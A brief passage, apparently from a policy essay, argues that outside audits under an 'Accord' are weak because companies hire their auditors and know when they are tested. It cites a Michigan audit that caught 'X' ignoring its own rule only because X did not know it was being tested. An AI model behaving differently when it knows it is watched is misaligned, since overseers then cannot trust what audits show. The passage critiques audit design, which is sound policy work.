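Outside auditors could make internal work easier to check, but under the Accord the companies hire the auditors and will know when they are being audited. The Michigan audit was able to catch X ignoring its own rule because X did not know it was being tested.
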